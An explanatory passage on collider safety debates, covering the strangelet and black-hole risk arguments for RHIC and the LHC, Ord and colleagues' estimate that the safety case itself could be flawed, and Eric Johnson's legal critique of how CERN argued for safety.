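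An earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, had already been running for about five years when they published. Its safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, points out that the Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic rays striking its bare surface, and that stars still form from gas that would have swept up any strangelets. A related analysis took about 30 steps to put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the estimated risk.

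The legal scholar Eric Johnson objects to how physicists made the case for safety. His history of the dispute, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), begins in 1999, with an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists working on models with extra dimensions suggested that the Large Hadron Collider might make one every second. CERN's 2003 study then relied on Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed from a black hole, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it. The argument from dense stars followed in 2008. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed that too, and received answers to some of his points.

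Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, adds that there were hardly any disinterested experts, because about half of the world's particle physicists use CERN. He says that all five members of the 2008 group came from CERN's theory division, although their paper lists one at an institute in Moscow. CERN also told its officials to describe the probability of disaster as zero instead of very small. Since courts can't check the physics, he proposes that they examine the incentives of the people making a safety argument and how many judgement calls it contains.

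None of this shows that the collider was dangerous, and Johnson doesn't claim it does. Careful reviewers should replace a weak argument with a better one. Johnson's complaint applies most strongly to the certainty with which physicists announced each version. Ord and colleagues calculate what that certainty would require. If society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the risk of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a number that low. Steps 1 and 2 might make it plausible if they are counted as separate arguments, since a flaw in the argument from dense stars would leave both intact. The estimate would then have to allow for flaws in those steps as well.

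The collider began high-energy collisions in 2010, and searches there have found no microscopic black holes. Serious flaws in these safety arguments seem to be much more common than one in 10,000, since physicists had to repair or replace several of the arguments within a decade. None of the flaws led to disaster, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because nobody would have survived such a disaster to record it.
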